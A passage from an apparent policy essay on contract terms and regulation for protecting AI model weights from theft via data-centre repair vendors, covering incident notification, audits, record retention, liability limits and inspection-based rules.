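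**Notification.** Deadlines add up when each company tells only its own customer. In this example, four links separate the subcontractor from the developer, so if every contract allows 72 hours, the developer might not learn of a stolen laptop for 12 days. By then, the thief could have used its passwords many times. The subcontractor should instead alert every company in the chain directly, within hours, even if it does not yet know what happened.

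A NIST control enhancement covers sharing incident information with suppliers, who can often help to find the cause. The contract should let the operator delay sharing it when the supplier's own engineer is a suspect.

**Audit.** Large cloud providers usually give customers an outside auditor's report instead of letting them inspect the building. This is reasonable, because inspectors from hundreds of customers would themselves be a security problem. But a general report may not cover how well escorts supervise GPU repairs. The developer could ask for the records of every visit to the servers it rents, and for the results of a penetration test that includes a fake repair. Several customers could share the cost of one test.

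**Evidence.** Each company should keep its records for the same period, or the shortest period will limit any investigation. If an operator keeps session logs for two years but the vendor deletes its records after 90 days, investigators may see what an account did but not who was using it. The contract should require the vendor to stop deleting records when the operator asks, and should specify who stores a suspicious part and which laboratory may examine it.

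Repair deadlines can undermine the other contract terms. A cooling firm that pays a penalty for every late hour has a reason to bring whoever is available and to argue with an escort who stops the work. The repair clock should therefore pause whenever security staff halt a job in good faith. The firm would then owe no penalty for the wait, and the operator would have to accept the delay its own staff caused.

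**Liability.** Contracts commonly limit a supplier's liability, often to about a year's fees. Under a support contract worth $1 million a year, that would cover 0.5% of the cost of a model that took $200 million to train. Raising the limit is of little use with a small mechanical firm, which would go bankrupt long before it paid that much. Insurance might cover physical damage, but a stolen model is hard to value, and the developer would still have to prove which visit caused the loss. The terms on access and evidence are therefore more useful than a high liability limit.

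A developer may not get all these terms. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few companies make AI hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining position. Server makers face more competition than chipmakers, so they may be more willing to agree. If a vendor refuses, the operator can often do the work itself, for example by buying training and spare boards instead of on-site repairs.

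### Whether to make the rules binding

The strongest argument for binding rules is that a developer does not suffer all the harm from a theft. If a state or criminal group misuses a stolen model, many of the victims will be people who had no say in how the developer guarded it. A company that delays repairs to check engineers properly also loses time to competitors that do not, and a law would impose the same delay on all of them. A law would also help with reluctant vendors, because a chipmaker can refuse one customer's terms more easily than terms that all its customers are legally required to obtain.

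Critics answer that companies will work to pass the audit and neglect defending against attackers. Target, for example, received certification under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves entered its network. Microsoft's digital escorts are a closer parallel, because they satisfied a rule about who could handle the data but did not make the work much safer.

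NIST's catalogue could fail in the same way, because it leaves many details for each organisation to fill in. An operator decides how often to review its tools, for instance, so reviewing them every ten years would satisfy the wording. NIST warns that "simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure", but an auditor in a hurry may accept a document that does little more than restate them. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

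Binding rules can also go unenforced, as the South Korean ban on subcontracting did at Daejeon.

These failures are better arguments against vague or unchecked rules than against all rules. A law could require a few things that an inspector can test in a day. The inspector could pick ten recent repairs and ask for the engineer's confirmed name, the session recording and the firmware check for each. They could also time how long staff take to disconnect a vendor from a live session. The law could also require developers to report any theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt. Operators could still choose their own locks, software and vetting firms, which matters because attack methods change faster than laws.

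Such inspections would cost money, and the government would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who understand GPU servers. The inspectors would also be outsiders with access to the most sensitive rooms. A regulator that collected every site's network plans and test results would become an attractive target for attackers, so its staff should examine those records at the facility and take away only their findings.
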